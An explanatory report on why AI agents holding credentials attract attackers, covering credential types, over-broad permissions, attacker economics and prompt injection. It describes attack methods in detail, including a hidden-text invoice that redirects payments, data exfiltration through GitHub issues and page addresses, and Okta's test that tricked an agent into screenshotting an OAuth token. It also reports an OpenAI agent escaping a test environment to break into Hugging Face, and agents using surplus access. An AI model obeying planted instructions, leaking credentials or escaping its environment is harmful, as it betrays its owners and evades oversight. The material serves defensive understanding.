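# AI agents with credentials as targets for attackers

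## What access do AI agents hold, and in what form?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser, a code repository or a payment service. Most of these tools belong to services with their own access rules, so an agent can do little until somebody gives it a credential. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key (a long secret string that identifies a program to a service), a token, a certificate or a session cookie. Agents now hold many credentials. Some people in computer security think attackers go after whoever holds working access, regardless of rank, and will therefore come to prefer agents to people as targets. How plausible this is depends partly on which credentials agents hold and how easily an attacker who steals them can use them elsewhere.

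### From one task to many tool calls

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, and an actor carries out each step, usually by calling a tool. In simple agents, one model does both jobs. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching or reading a file, while others change something by sending an email, writing a file or running a command. The result of each call goes into the model's context (the text it works from), and the model then picks the next call.

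Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The application that runs the agent connects to one or more MCP servers, requests a list of tools from each, and calls those tools by name (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). The MCP server often holds the credential for the service it connects to.

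In a hypothetical software firm with 40 employees, an agent can read the shared mailbox where suppliers write, write to the code repository, use a role in the firm's cloud account and pay invoices. When the office manager types one sentence asking it to deal with the unpaid bills, the agent uses valid credentials for four separate systems. It searches the mailbox with an OAuth token and finds a contractor's invoice for a week of programming. It checks the repository with an access token to confirm that the contractor's code arrived. It uses its cloud role to open the contract in the firm's storage and compare the daily rate. Then it sends a payment order with an API key.

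None of those systems can detect what prompted a request. The manager's sentence and the contractor's email both reach the model as text, which is what prompt injection exploits. A prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it appears in content the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. An agent that obeys it becomes a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program tricked by one party into using authority it received from another.

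### The main kinds of credential

The table gives the usual pattern for each kind. Services differ, and lifetimes in particular depend on settings that the issuer or the customer can change.

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | Does a copy work elsewhere? | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service, at a developer's request | Often until somebody revokes it | Usually yes | Whatever the developer selected, or the default |
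| Delegated OAuth token | The service, after a user clicks "allow" | Often about an hour, with renewal until somebody revokes the grant | Yes, unless the service ties it to a key | The approved scope, within the user's own rights |
| Service account or cloud role | The firm's administrator, through the cloud provider | The account is permanent; a role's temporary credentials usually last hours | Usually yes, until expiry | Whatever the attached policy allows |
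| Browser session | A website, after login | From minutes to weeks | Often yes | Nearly everything the user can do on the site |
| Payment authority | A bank, card issuer or payment service | Until expiry or cancellation | Depends on the form | Spending, up to any limit |

The column on copies matters most when a credential is stolen. A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who presents it, including someone with a stolen copy. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents mostly inherit bearer secrets from the developer whose machine they run on, and that these secrets work from any machine. The alternative is to bind a token to a private key that stays with the client, so that the token alone is useless. Standards for this exist, but OAuth and MCP issue plain bearer tokens by default.

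The simplest form of access is an API key, which a developer generates on a service's settings page and pastes into the agent's configuration. GitHub's personal access tokens work much the same way and carry the rights of the person who created them.

OAuth is the standard behind the screen on which an application asks to read your email or calendar. It provides delegated access, which means that a user permits an application to act for them within a stated scope. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorising agents. But an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which Ganesan cites, found that only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. One weakness of OAuth is that people forget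 what they have approved. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports customer data from the security company Nudge Security, according to which grants often last long after the employee stops using the tool.

Service accounts belong to software rather than to a person, which makes them machine identities (also called non-human identities). A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, receiving new short-lived credentials each time. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but it doesn't limit what the role can do. If the role can delete a database, the program can do so for as long as it keeps renewing the role. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that MCP servers widely reuse one authorisation across callers without checking which caller is making the request.

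Browser agents often need no credential of their own, because they work inside a session that the user has already opened. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), the identity-security company Token Security describes its agent Rehearsal, which opens pages and fills in forms on the company's platform. The company admits that, by default, Rehearsal broke the advice the company gives its customers. The agent had all of the user's access, and the server could not distinguish its clicks from the user's, because a session cookie does not identify who is controlling the browser. Token Security could restrict Rehearsal because it owned both the agent and the site, but a firm whose agent operates on someone else's website does not have that control.

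An agent's authority to make payments may be a card saved in a browser, a key for a payment service, or the right to press "approve" in the accounting system. Companies are now also writing payment protocols for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. In this scenario, an attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments. The 40-person firm has also chosen to combine access to email and money.

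### Where the credentials sit

Developers commonly put keys in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any programs it launches normally inherit these variables, which is convenient but also exposes the keys to more programs. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined, every tool process, sub-agent and MCP server inherited the credentials, and any other program running under the same user account could read them.

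Credentials are also commonly stored in configuration files. A developer's machine may hold an SSH key for logging in to servers, a cloud profile and a token for publishing software packages, all in files that an agent on that machine can open. Agent software has added more such files, and the scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) has to parse nine MCP configuration formats. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for healthcare agents, reports that an internal audit of the agent fleet found credentials in shell start-up files, in project files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

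A browser profile is the folder where a browser keeps cookies and saved passwords. An agent that controls the user's browser relies on this folder even if its contents are never passed to the model. Firms that use several AI providers often run a gateway, a server that forwards requests from many applications to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gateway holds the firm's keys for all these providers, so one machine stores keys that would otherwise be spread over many.

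More careful firms use a vault, a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them on request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) notes that an ordinary vault, like plaintext storage, still puts the raw key at some point into memory that the host machine can reach.

The worst place for a key is probably the model's context. Users put keys there by pasting them into a chat so that the agent can continue its task. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that the damage is then hard to limit, because the key spreads into systems built to retain and retrieve text. Deleting the message may leave other copies behind.

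### Why agents get more access than they need

Least privilege is the principle of giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an ordinary set-up that falls far short of this, in which a coding assistant connects to GitHub through an MCP server using a classic personal access token with the broad "repo" scope. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. A task such as summarising one repository's open issues needs only two read-only tools.

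A narrower token would do for that task. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may concern another repository. Agents are useful because they take on varied work, so any fixed set of permissions that covers all of it will be broader than most tasks need. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

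Agents' excess access grows when they inherit permissions from the people who build them. Markovic reports that employees who build agents inside a customer database or project tracker often run them on their own OAuth grant or API key, so a sales manager's agent can reach whatever the manager can. The agent may keep that access after its creator changes jobs within the company. The rights people pass on are often too broad already. In some of the business environments covered by the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) from Oso, which sells authorisation software, nearly 30% of users had administrator access, compared with around 5% in many organisations.

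Defaults and friction account for much of the rest. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least-chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio offers a believable explanation. He says firms do not want to break a workflow that has just become useful, so they plan to tighten it later but rarely do.

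Several surveys from 2026 try to measure how common this is. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Respondents could name more than one arrangement, and 43% said that agents used shared service accounts, 36% that they had a dedicated identity, and 31% that they ran under a human user's identity. A third did not know how often the agents' credentials were replaced. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

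*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs. Three in ten let agents share the credentials that their ordinary API clients use, and about a third had given agents their own identity, close to Baron's figure. Credential sharing was more common among companies that design their software around APIs from the start (43.2%) than among those that do not (23.0%), perhaps because the first group runs many more agents.

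Many organisations give their AI agents more access than they realise. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) covers research by Enterprise Management Associates and the vendor Cequence Security, which found that a third of agents had least-privilege access, although 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a study by Syskit, another vendor, in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

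All three of those vendors and Postman could profit from customers' concern, and a survey records what people believe about their permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) instead tested the behaviour of agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to give an agent a new ability. Of 16,743 user tasks constructed for the test, 7,033 triggered behaviour that went beyond what the task required. Slightly more than half of these cases involved extra actions, and the rest involved collecting extra data. The ratio describes a test set, not everyday use, but the results show that agents use surplus access even without an attacker.

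The 40-person firm's agent got its excess access in the usual ways. The office manager approved an OAuth scope that covers the whole shared mailbox. The repository token belongs to the lead developer and can write to every project. The cloud role is a broad default that nobody has narrowed, and the payment key works for any payee. The repository token and the payment key sit in a configuration file on the server where the agent runs. To settle the contractor's invoice, the agent only needed to read one email, one repository and one contract, and to pay one known supplier.

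## Why would attackers choose the holder of access over the holder of rank?

The managing director of the 40-person firm outranks everyone else there, but she has probably never logged in to the code repository or the cloud account. The agent can use both, and it can pay invoices. A thief could do more with the agent's access than with the director's. This is the reasoning behind the claim that attackers will turn from people to agents.

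### The forecast and the companies behind it

Dave Gerry runs Bugcrowd, a company that sells security testing by outside hackers. In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (September 2026), he predicts, "You're going to start to see agents getting hacked, not people." He expects agents to become "the No. 1 attack vector" because people have given them "the crown jewels to everything". He expects this to happen mostly inside companies, where most agents run. He adds that firms lose track of what is on their networks because AI has been switched on in software they approved long ago.

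Palo Alto Networks had already made nearly the same forecast for 2026. Its *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* says "adversaries will no longer make humans their primary target," because one good prompt injection can turn a trusted agent into an insider working for the attacker. The company sells the kind of "AI firewall" that the document calls essential.

Other forecasts are milder or concern different targets. Google Cloud expects "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems", as reported in Virtualization Review's *Google Cloud Predicts AI-Driven Cyber Threat Surge in 2026* (2025). That rise could happen even if people remain the main target. In *AI agents and identity risks*, the identity-security company CyberArk expects attackers to pursue the employees who build agents, because those employees will hold more access than before.

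All four companies sell security products and gain if customers believe them. The closest the Axios article comes to evidence is a figure from Cisco, another vendor, whose incident responders classed 60% of their 2024 cases as identity-based attacks. That figure supports the part of the claim about working access but provides little evidence about agents, which few firms had deployed by then.

### Administrators, engineers and support staff

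An official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described this reasoning in December 2012 in a series of posts on an internal discussion board, one of them titled "I hunt sys admins". The Intercept published the posts in 2014 from documents Edward Snowden had leaked. The official explains that system administrators are usually "a means to an end", and that the real target is an extremist or a foreign official who uses the network the administrator manages. To break into the network's equipment directly, the agency would need the network's layout, the passwords for its devices and a list of the addresses allowed to log in. The administrator's computer probably holds all of this. The official says administrators have the "keys to the kingdom", a phrase Palo Alto Networks now uses for AI agents.

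Most of the posts are about how to identify administrators. The official proposes finding the IP addresses from which people manage routers, then looking for logins to personal email and Facebook accounts from the same addresses. The agency could then keep a master list of administrators and attack those who run a given network as soon as a person of interest appeared on that network. The Intercept also reports that the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, targeted network engineers at the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom in an effort to monitor smartphones.

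Criminals have used the same approach. In July 2020 attackers telephoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT help desk and collected their passwords. According to Twitter, some of the employees they tricked first had no access to the tools that control users' accounts. The attackers used those logins to learn how the company worked, then targeted colleagues who did have access. This let them post as Barack Obama and Elon Musk without having to trick either man. New York's financial regulator estimated that they took about $118,000 through a bitcoin scam.

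In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records from its internal tools. The records included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords. The criminals could use them to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send money, and the balances showed which customers were worth targeting. They demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

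These famous cases happen to fit the claim, so they show that attackers sometimes choose access over rank, but not how often. Attackers can use rank too, mainly as a disguise. Palo Alto Networks also predicts AI-generated doubles of chief executives giving orders. In that kind of fraud, the criminal impersonates the boss to deceive the employee who can make the payment.

### What makes a target worth the effort

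An intelligence agency can spend heavily on one network, but a criminal has to make a profit. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out much of the economics in a series of papers that began in 2010. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* divides the attacker's job into choosing a target, getting in, and turning the access into money. An attack is worth making only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the cost, including the cost of finding victims and collecting the money.

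The expected profit per attempt on one kind of target is pV − c, where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker can extract from a success, and c is the cost of an attempt. V can be far smaller than the damage the attack causes. The Twitter attackers controlled some of the best-known accounts in the world but made about as much as a well-paid employee earns in a year.

How c changes with the number of targets matters as much as its size. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. Doubling the number of targets barely raises the total cost of a scalable attack, such as spam. The total cost of a targeted attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because somebody has to work on each one.

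Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than mass attacks. Herley uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, she must make about 900,000 times as much per person, through a higher success rate, richer victims or both. A higher success rate alone won't be enough. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalising phishing emails raised the share of people who fell for them from 16% to 72%, a factor of 4.5.

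An attacker who chooses her targets needs victims worth far more than average, and she can find them only if value is both concentrated and visible. She gains nothing by choosing if everybody has about the same amount to steal, and she can't find the few who have much more if they look like everyone else. Herley notes that wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average.

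Access inside a company is concentrated, and a job title often shows who has it. Rank is even more visible, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker can extract. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich.

Agents are attractive targets because they concentrate access, though they are hard to identify from outside. The 40-person firm's agent combines four kinds of access that a careful company would split between several employees. But a stranger who writes to the suppliers' mailbox can't easily tell whether a person or an agent will read the message, let alone whether the reader has a payment key.

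### How a shortage of good targets ruins an attack

Visibility matters so much because attacking the wrong targets costs money. Herley's 2012 paper calls a target viable if attacking it yields a net gain G, and assumes that attacking any other target loses C. If a share d of the population is viable, attacking everyone earns an average of dG − (1 − d)C per target, which is positive only when d > C/(G + C). If 1% of targets are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs for the attacker to profit.

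An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to guess which targets are viable, and even good guesses miss most of the viable ones. Herley gives an example in which the attacker's scoring method ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the whole top-scoring 1% of the population would lose money, the most profitable strategy reaches only about 5% of the viable targets. If attacking even the top 0.1% would lose money, it reaches about 0.2%. A tenfold fall in the density of viable targets can cut the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000 or more. Attackers learn to recognise viable targets mainly by finding many of them, which is hard to do without already recognising them. Anyone new to attacking agents starts without that experience.

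The paper's title refers to a way scammers avoid wasting time on people who won't fall for the scam. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off sceptical readers, so the scammer deals only with the gullible people who reply. Planted instructions may sort agents in a similar way. An agent with no payment tool can't obey an instruction to pay, so the attacker need not put any more effort into it.

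### An administrator and an agent compared

The formula could favour agents even when an administrator is more likely to fall for the attack and is worth more to the attacker. Suppose that researching and trying to deceive one administrator costs $2,000, while getting a malicious email in front of one agent costs $5.

| | Administrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Value of a success (V) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
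| Cost of an attempt (c) | $2,000 | $5 |
| Expected gain (pV) | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit (pV − c) | $2,000 | $995 |
| Expected profit per dollar spent | $1 | $199 |

An attempt on the administrator has about twice the expected profit of an attempt on an agent, but attacking agents earns 199 times as much per dollar spent. With $2,000, the attacker can try one administrator, for an expected profit of $2,000, or 400 agents, for an expected profit of $398,000.

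The table leaves out the cost of designing an attack that gets past an agent's defences. If that cost is $50,000, the attacker needs 51 agents to recover it (50,000 ÷ 995, rounded up). The attacker needs 102 agents to gain more than they would by spending the same total on attacking administrators.

If the attempts are independent, an attacker who breaks even on average still has about a 60% chance (0.99^51) of failing all 51 times and losing the whole $50,000. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because many firms run the same few models, so an attack that works on one agent may work on hundreds, and one that fails may fail everywhere.

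The example also assumes that every agent has something worth stealing. If only one in ten does, the expected profit falls to $95 per attempt and the attacker needs 527 agents to recover the development cost. If one in a hundred does, those figures become $5 and 10,000. Below one in 200, each attempt loses money on average. The administrator attack has a much higher threshold, losing money if fewer than half of the supposed administrators have the expected access. The low cost of attacking each agent largely makes up for not knowing which ones have valuable access, and this is probably the best economic argument for expecting attacks on agents.

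### When agents would come first

Whether an attacker should prefer agents depends on whether the attacker is short of money or targets. A criminal gang with limited money and many possible victims should compare pV/c, the gain per dollar, which in the example is much higher for agents. Someone who wants the secrets of one particular company has few targets and should compare pV − c, the profit per target, which is higher for the administrator. The NSA official was in the second position, and so is anyone spying on a competitor.

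A spy can try both. An attempt on the agent costs only $5, so it makes sense to start there unless a failure would alert the company. In the example, if an attempt on the agent always alerted the company and cut the chance of deceiving the administrator from 2% to 1.5%, the expected value of attacking the administrator would fall by $1,000, and the attempt on the agent would not be worth making.

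Attacking agents in bulk is profitable for the gang only if several conditions hold at once. Attempts must stay cheap, which they do while anyone can put text in front of an agent by sending an email. Enough agents must hold valuable access, and the surveys of excess permissions suggest that many do. Enough of them must also be similar for the gang to recover its development costs before an AI company changes its model and the attack stops working. Finally, the gang must be able to turn the access into money without much work on each victim. If every success needs a week of skilled labour, that labour limits how many victims the gang can profit from, however many agents it compromises.

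Development costs also affect when attackers switch targets. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams show that a large initial cost gives attackers a reason to put off new methods. Their model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. A gang that still makes good money from phishing employees has little reason to spend $50,000 learning to attack agents. Agents could therefore be the better target for some time before attackers switch to them. A toolkit sold to many attackers would shorten the delay, since each buyer would pay only a fraction of the development cost.

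### Most possible attacks never pay

Security researchers have often demonstrated attacks that criminals did not go on to use. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of a bank customer whose account an attacker may get into by knowing her dog's name. Finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. They conclude that many attacks can't be made profitable even when profitable targets exist. The same may be true of attacks on agents. When a researcher hijacks one agent, this shows that the probability of success (p) is above zero, but it doesn't establish the value of the target (V) or the cost of the attack (c).

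Attackers often struggle to turn access into money. Herley observes that banks can reverse most transfers after discovering fraud. Thieves therefore need "mules", people who receive the stolen money and forward it in an irreversible form, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Stolen passwords were plentiful and mules were scarce, which may explain why bank credentials reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

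This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that only count how many agents hold credentials, but it applies less to business agents than to the consumer accounts Herley mainly had in mind. He mentions ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only as one more possible source of income. Extorting companies has since become a large criminal business, and it doesn't require mules. Access to a firm's customer records or production systems is worth more to an extortionist than a private email account was to a spammer, although Coinbase's refusal to pay shows that payment is not guaranteed. An agent that can spend money might let attackers turn access into cash in fewer steps.

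### If attempts are cheap, why choose?

The opposite objection is that, with automation, attackers will soon stop selecting targets at all. In *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, Ramnath (2026) writes, "An attacker with AI doesn't need to choose targets." He says attackers used to decide which accounts were worth testing and left many credentials untested, but an AI system that gets into a network can collect every key it finds and try them all. His employer, 1Password, sells tools for removing such keys.

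In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda argues that attackers now ask how many attempts they can afford rather than which target to pick. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators recorded about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

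lucavauda also sees the limits of this arithmetic. An intrusion is a chain of steps, so the chances of passing each step multiply, and if one step is impossible no number of attempts will help. Nor are the attempts independent, though here that favours the attacker, because the OpenAI agent used what it learned from one attempt in the next.

At $20 per attempt, trying ten million small firms once each would cost $200 million, so a criminal would still have to choose among them. "Every attack costs you something," Herley told the workshop where he presented his 2010 paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). He also notes that mass attacks are conspicuous and so alert defenders. This protection can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face case, where thousands of failed actions hid the few that worked. The company's monitoring system connected the signals, but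 it rated their severity too low and woke nobody.

Ramnath's argument is stronger for attackers who are already inside a network. Trying one more credential there takes almost no effort, so they will take the agent's along with everybody else's. If most attacks come to look like this, firms will have to protect their agents' credentials. But such attacks would not confirm the prediction by Gerry and Palo Alto Networks that attackers would pick agents over people, because these attackers take every credential they find.

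Automation also makes people cheaper to attack. In 2010 Herley calculated that personalising the messages in the spam campaign would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one, which ruled out any human effort. Language models can now personalise every message without human effort. Google's forecast, as Virtualization Review reports it, includes phone calls in which a cloned voice poses as an executive or as IT staff. The attackers who got into Twitter used the same method but had to make the calls themselves. In the worked example, the agent returns more per dollar only because an attempt on the administrator costs $2,000. If automation cut that to $20 and nothing else changed, the administrator would return as much per dollar as the agent and four times as much per attempt.

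## How does an attacker turn an agent's access to their own use?

An attacker who wants somebody else's access usually steals a credential first, as the Twitter attackers did. With an AI agent, the attacker can often skip the theft and steer the agent into using its credential for them, which is called hijacking. The services the agent uses then receive a valid key from the usual machine, so an alarm that looks for logins from unfamiliar places doesn't go off.

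### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

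That directory also held the company's billing file. One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It needs Tymshare's permission to save the statistics and the customer's permission to save the debugging output, but when it asks the operating system to open a file, it cannot specify which permission it is using.

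The 40-person firm's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It reads text from suppliers but acts with the firm's authority, so it can make payments from the firm's account that a supplier can't. The agent is more exposed than the compiler in two ways. Customers could give the compiler only a file name, which Tymshare could have checked against a list of protected files, whereas an email can contain any request in any wording. Tymshare's customers also had accounts with the company, while anyone who knows the address can write to the suppliers' mailbox.

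### From a planted email to a payment

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, without ever talking to the agent. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

Suppose an attacker emails the firm an ordinary-looking invoice. The attacker has added a paragraph below the total, in white text on a white background, claiming that the firm has approved a new bank account for all supplier payments this month and giving the account number. A person who opened the email would see only the invoice.

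The hidden paragraph has no effect until the office manager asks the agent to deal with the unpaid bills. The agent then searches the mailbox, and the mail tool returns the full text of every matching message, including the hidden paragraph, because colour is only formatting. The agent's software adds all of this text to the model's context, alongside the manager's request.

If the model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the job, it writes a payment order containing the attacker's account number. The software around the model attaches the payment key and sends the order, so the payment can happen even if the model has never had access to the key. The payment service receives a properly authorised order from a customer that pays invoices every week. The agent then tells the manager that it has paid the bills.

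The attacker needed only an email address to write to, but the attack worked only if the agent opened the message during a task in which it could make payments and the model failed to recognize the trick. Some models fail to do so far more often than others.

Researchers have planted instructions in many other places. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, hijacked OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas with a single comment on X. According to Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, the team used the browser to send phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and to place an Amazon order on the victim's card. The researchers needed somewhere to post a comment and a victim whose browser would read it while logged in to WhatsApp and Amazon.

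eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes an earlier Zenity demonstration, in which an email triggered an injection in ChatGPT. It gave the researchers access to the user's linked Google Drive and let them plant false memories that could affect later sessions. Israeli researchers hijacked Google's Gemini assistant with prompts hidden in calendar invitations and used it to control internet-connected devices, as The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports. The attackers in these two cases needed only to be able to send the victim an email or an invitation. OpenAI and Google both added protections after the researchers reported the attacks.

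### Why models mix up instructions and data

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The agent's software marks which parts are the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and tool results, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than tool results. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is a tendency learned from examples. Nothing outside the model stops the text of an email from influencing the next tool call.

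Database programmers faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name. They can prevent it by sending their own command separately from the name, so that the database fixes the command's meaning before it handles the name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent boundary, and suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Nobody yet knows how to repair a model the way Tymshare could have repaired its compiler.

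Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the confusion in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They took short instructions that leave an obvious trace in the answer, such as a question with a one-word reply, and placed each one once among the model's instructions and once inside the text it was supposed to process. A model that separates the two perfectly would obey the instruction in the first position and ignore it in the second. A model's score is the share of instructions it ignored in the second position, counting only those it obeyed in the first. None of the models scored well. Better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injections.

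Training a model to ignore every instruction in the content it reads would not be a good solution either, because people ask agents to follow the set-up steps in a file or do what a client wants in an email. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the agent's owner would want, and the text alone often doesn't show either. According to The Decoder, Zenity's Michael Bargury calls protections that rely on the model's judgement "an imaginary boundary", in contrast to technical limits that make an action impossible.

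### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection, a term Simon Willison coined in 2022: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending out the private data. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

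One of Willison's examples is an attack that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025 on agents connected to GitHub through its MCP server. The attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) on one of the victim's public repositories. When the victim asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's issue, opens the victim's private repositories, and copies what it finds into a proposed change on the public repository, where anyone can read it. The GitHub MCP server alone gave the agent all three capabilities.

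The attacker needed only a GitHub account, but the victim's token had to cover both public and private repositories. The classic tokens that Parkinson and colleagues describe cover both. Invariant Labs said the fault was not in the server's code, so GitHub could not simply patch it. The company recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session.

People easily overlook tools that can send data out when that isn't their obvious purpose. An agent without an email tool can still leak a customer list if an attacker gets it to request a page from the attacker's site with the list in the page's address. The attacker then reads the address in their server's log. Loading an image from the attacker's site works the same way. Untrusted content can also come from unexpected places. Zenity Labs reports stealing data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, through Web-to-Lead, a feature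 that saves submissions from a form on a company's public website as records in its customer database. The victim did not have to click on anything.

Willison's test concerns data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do harm. The attacker who hid a paragraph in the invoice needed only an agent that read untrusted content and had a tool that could do damage, in that case the payment key, and the firm's agent did not have to reveal anything.

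### Capturing the owner's channel to the agent

An attacker who can give an agent orders as its owner doesn't need to disguise them as data. Many people control their agents from a phone through a chat app, and whoever takes over the chat account also takes over the agent.

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this at Okta, which sells identity and access products. They used OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can read and write files, search the web and, if the user allows it, run commands. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test assumed that the owner had given OpenClaw full access to a computer, including Keychain, Apple's password store, and regularly gave it orders over Telegram. It also assumed that the attacker had already taken over the owner's Telegram account.

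Testers acting as the attacker wanted to get an OAuth token from an agent. The agent would probably have refused to send it, so they asked it to retrieve the token but not show it in Telegram, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and agreed to display the token in a terminal window on the owner's computer. The testers then sent a command that restarted the agent and cleared its memory of the conversation. Finally, they asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent no longer had a record of what was in the terminal window, so it took the screenshot and posted it in the Telegram chat with the token visible.

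The test began as hijacking but became theft when the token left the machine. The model's caution depended on its record of what it had just done, which anyone with access to the owner's account could erase. Kirk and Daly point out that the attacker could also have edited the agent's long-term memory files.

Some of the other tests used simpler tricks. An agent running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to act as an IT helpdesk administrator, fetched a Wi-Fi password from Keychain and sent it to the attacker through Telegram. It had access because the user had earlier clicked "always allow" for that kind of item. Another agent handed over the token for a test Gmail account, then immediately warned that posting it in Telegram was dangerous and that the user should revoke it. Still, Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the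 credentials in its context.

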